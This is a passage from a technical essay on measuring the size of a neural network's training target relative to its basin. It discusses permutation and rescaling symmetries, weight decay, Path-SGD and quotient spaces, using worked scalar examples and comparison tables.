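The difference shrinks exponentially, and the unit approaches the balanced copy. With $\lambda=0.0005$, a learning rate of 0.1 and no momentum, the difference takes about 10,000 steps to fall to 37% of its starting value.

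Slow decay may be one reason why the small networks that Laurent and colleagues trained never reached the rescaling with the smallest sum of squared weights. Noise in SGD is another possible reason. If $g_w$ and $g_v$ are the batch gradients for the incoming and outgoing weights, a finite step adds

$$\eta^2\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2-\lVert g_v\rVert^2\big)$$

to the difference. Batch gradients usually don't vanish at the end of training, and those of a unit with many inputs generally differ in length even when $w$ and $v$ are equally long. This term can therefore keep pushing the unit away from balance while weight decay pulls it back.

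With weight decay, rescaled copies of a network no longer have equal loss. If the regularised loss defines the target, the target no longer contains whole rescaling orbits, but it still contains every reordering of each network in it.

Another option is to change the optimiser so that scale no longer matters. Du and colleagues recount that Neyshabur and colleagues proposed a variant of SGD in 2015, called Path-SGD, which outperformed gradient descent and AdaGrad on several classification tasks. It measures steps through products of weights along paths from input to output. For the scalar unit with desired output $c$, such a rule divides the gradient of $u$ by $v^2$ and the gradient of $v$ by $u^2$. With $z=uv$, the updates are

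$$u\to u-\eta\,\frac{z-c}{v},\qquad v\to v-\eta\,\frac{z-c}{u}.$$

For small steps, the product changes by about $-2\eta(z-c)$ whichever rescaled copy we start from, so training defines a process on the rescaling quotient.

Such a rule doesn't necessarily make training easier. With infinitely small steps, it conserves the ratio $u/v$, so it can't turn a positive outgoing weight into a negative one. For the target $-1$, the optimiser now treats the copies $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$ alike, but both fail, including the one that succeeded before.

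### Arguments for each space

The best argument for judging size in the quotient is that unit labels don't affect behaviour. Swapping two units changes neither what a network outputs nor what it learns next. We wouldn't say that renaming a network's units gave training more possible outcomes.

Piven and colleagues provide practical support for ignoring unit labels. They trained one generator on 10,000 MNIST classifiers and another on 50,000 CIFAR-10 classifiers, without aligning the units. Both generators treat networks that differ only in unit order alike. Their outputs scored 0.91 and 0.92 on a measure of how closely the accuracy and similarity of generated networks match those of independently trained ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The best competing methods scored 0.59 and 0.64. The methods differ in more than their treatment of unit order, so the gap can't be attributed to symmetry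 alone, but the result shows that a generator can reproduce these statistics without unit labels.

Miyagawa's published argument for removing symmetries before measuring concerns flatness, so applying it to the size of a training target is a reconstruction. The argument works well for permutations. For rescalings, it needs a metric or measure that the quotient doesn't supply, and a reason to treat starting points as equivalent when training from them leads to different results.

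The argument for weight space, also a reconstruction, starts from the fact that training happens there. Random initialisation picks weights, gradient steps change them, and a disturbance to a run changes the numbers in the computer's memory. Flint's definition in *The ground of optimization* fits this view because it concerns configurations of part of the physical world.

The same small change to a weight can affect the output very differently at different rescaled copies. For the scalar unit with target 1, adding 0.1 to $v$ raises the output from 1 to 1.1 at $(1,1)$ and from 1 to 2 at $(10,0.1)$. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent corrects small errors at the balanced copy and amplifies them at the unbalanced one. If the training target should include only points that training returns to after a small disturbance, it excludes the unbalanced copy.

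This requirement also lets the weight-space view avoid the problem of infinite volume without a quotient, because the learning rate excludes the far ends of the orbit. With squared loss $\tfrac12(uv-1)^2$ and a learning rate of 0.1, an exact solution is stable only if $u^2+v^2$ is below 20. On the hyperbola $uv=1$, that means $u$ must lie between about 0.22 and 4.47. With a tolerance of 0.01, the solutions in this range have an area of about 0.06, while the full low-loss set has infinite area.

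Weight space also omits part of the training state. Adam's next step depends on its running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient, so its full state contains three numbers for each weight. A network with low loss can leave the target if those averages keep moving its weights. Anyone who insists on the space where training physically happens should therefore include the averages as well.

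The case for judging by function is that the loss depends only on a network's outputs, and users care about what a network does. On this view, removing permutations and rescalings but leaving other equivalences looks arbitrary. The two versions of the tent function are just as interchangeable to a user as two reordered networks. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* groups training results by function, but it studies how often training finds each function, not whether the target is small. The argument about target size is again a reconstruction.

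The weakness of judging the target in the quotient is that a function doesn't determine how training will change it. The starts $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$ compute the same function, but only one reaches the target $-1$. The idle scalar unit $(1,0)$ and the dead unit $(-1,1)$ both output zero for positive inputs, but only the idle one can learn from a positive training input. We can define a target as a set of functions, but we still need the weights to find its basin.

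### Comparing the target with its basin

Permutations drop out of the comparison between target and basin, because both sets contain every reordering of their members.

Rescalings are harder because they can affect the target and the basin differently. For the scalar unit with target $-1$, gradient flow and standard Gaussian starting weights, training succeeds if $u$ is positive and either $v$ is negative or $u$ is larger than $v$. These starts have probability $\tfrac14+\tfrac18=\tfrac38$. With a tolerance of 0.01, the low-loss set has probability 0.00134, the same as for target 1, so it accounts for about 0.36% of the basin's probability.

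It isn't clear which orbits belong to the basin on the quotient, because every orbit with positive $u$ and a positive product $uv$ has some members that succeed and some that fail.

| What we count as the basin | Probability of the basin | Target as a fraction of it |
|---|---|---|
| Only orbits whose members all succeed | 1/4 | 0.54% |
| Individual starts that succeed | 3/8 | 0.36% |
| Every orbit with at least one successful member | 1/2 | 0.27% |

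The push-forward measure preserves the size of any set of whole orbits, but the basin contains only part of some orbits. One way to avoid the ambiguity is to give each orbit a probability of success, based on how likely its members are at initialisation. This recovers the total of 3/8, but it uses the distribution on weight space.

The measure matters more than the choice between these rows. If we use ordinary area in a box with sides from $-B$ to $B$ instead of the Gaussian distribution, the target fills about 0.061% of the basin for $B=10$ and 0.000018% for $B=1{,}000$. The functions and the training rule are the same in both cases. Anyone who claims that the target is small therefore needs to specify which starting weights they consider and how likely each one is.

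For ordinary training, the initialisation distribution is the natural choice because it describes the starts people use. If almost every random start succeeds, the basin has probability close to 1, and the target's fraction of the basin is close to the low-loss set's fraction of weight space.

Counting every function equally can make the target look billions of times smaller than it is for random weights. In the network with seven yes-or-no inputs that Valle Pérez and colleagues studied, fixing the correct output for 64 of the 128 possible input combinations leaves $2^{64}$ of the $2^{128}$ functions, or about one in $2\times10^{19}$. But if the correct outputs come from a simple function that appeared repeatedly in ten billion random draws, random weights fit them with a probability of at least roughly one in $10^{10}$. Weighting each function by the total probability of its weight vectors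 gives the weight-space share again.

### Counting equal losses as one

In the most extreme quotient, all weight vectors with equal loss count as one point. The whole space then becomes an interval of possible losses, and the low-loss set becomes a short piece at the lower end.

Suppose losses run from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 0.01. The target is then one thousandth of the interval by length, even if 99% of random networks already have a loss below 0.01 and need almost no training. The push-forward measure would instead give the target a size of 99%.

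The length is also arbitrary, because we can change it by relabeling the points without changing any network. If we label each point by the square of its loss, the target shrinks to one millionth of the interval. If we use the logarithm, the target becomes infinitely long.

This limit case is a reconstruction, but *Defining optimization* discusses a related problem, called trivial optimization targets. Whatever path a system takes, one could claim that the system was optimizing for the path's exact endpoint. The essay doesn't treat this as a serious challenge, but says that a good definition has to deal with it.

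Calling the equivalence a symmetry doesn't help. In their most general definition, Zhao and colleagues allow any one-to-one transformation of weight space that preserves the loss. Swapping any two weight vectors with equal loss and leaving all others fixed meets this definition, so under the full group of such transformations, all weight vectors with the same loss form a single orbit. Zhao and colleagues note that people usually work with smaller groups because the full group is hard to describe. A better reason is that the full group merges networks with nothing in common except their loss.

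An equivalence therefore needs a justification besides making the target small. The table below compares some possible reasons to treat different weight vectors as the same, assuming gradient descent and the usual random initialisation.

| Weight vectors we count as one | Same output on every input | Equivalent results after training | Equal probability density at initialisation |
|---|---|---|---|
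| Reordered copies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rescaled copies | Yes | Not in general | Not in general |
| All networks with the same function | Yes | Not in general | Not in general |
| All networks with equal loss | Not in general | Not in general | Not in general |

Reordered copies meet every condition, so we can merge them without affecting the comparison between target and basin. Rescaled copies compute the same function, which is a good reason to merge them if we only want to describe what a trained network does. If we also want to say how training reached that network, we have to keep track of the copies' scales or use an optimiser that is unaffected by them.
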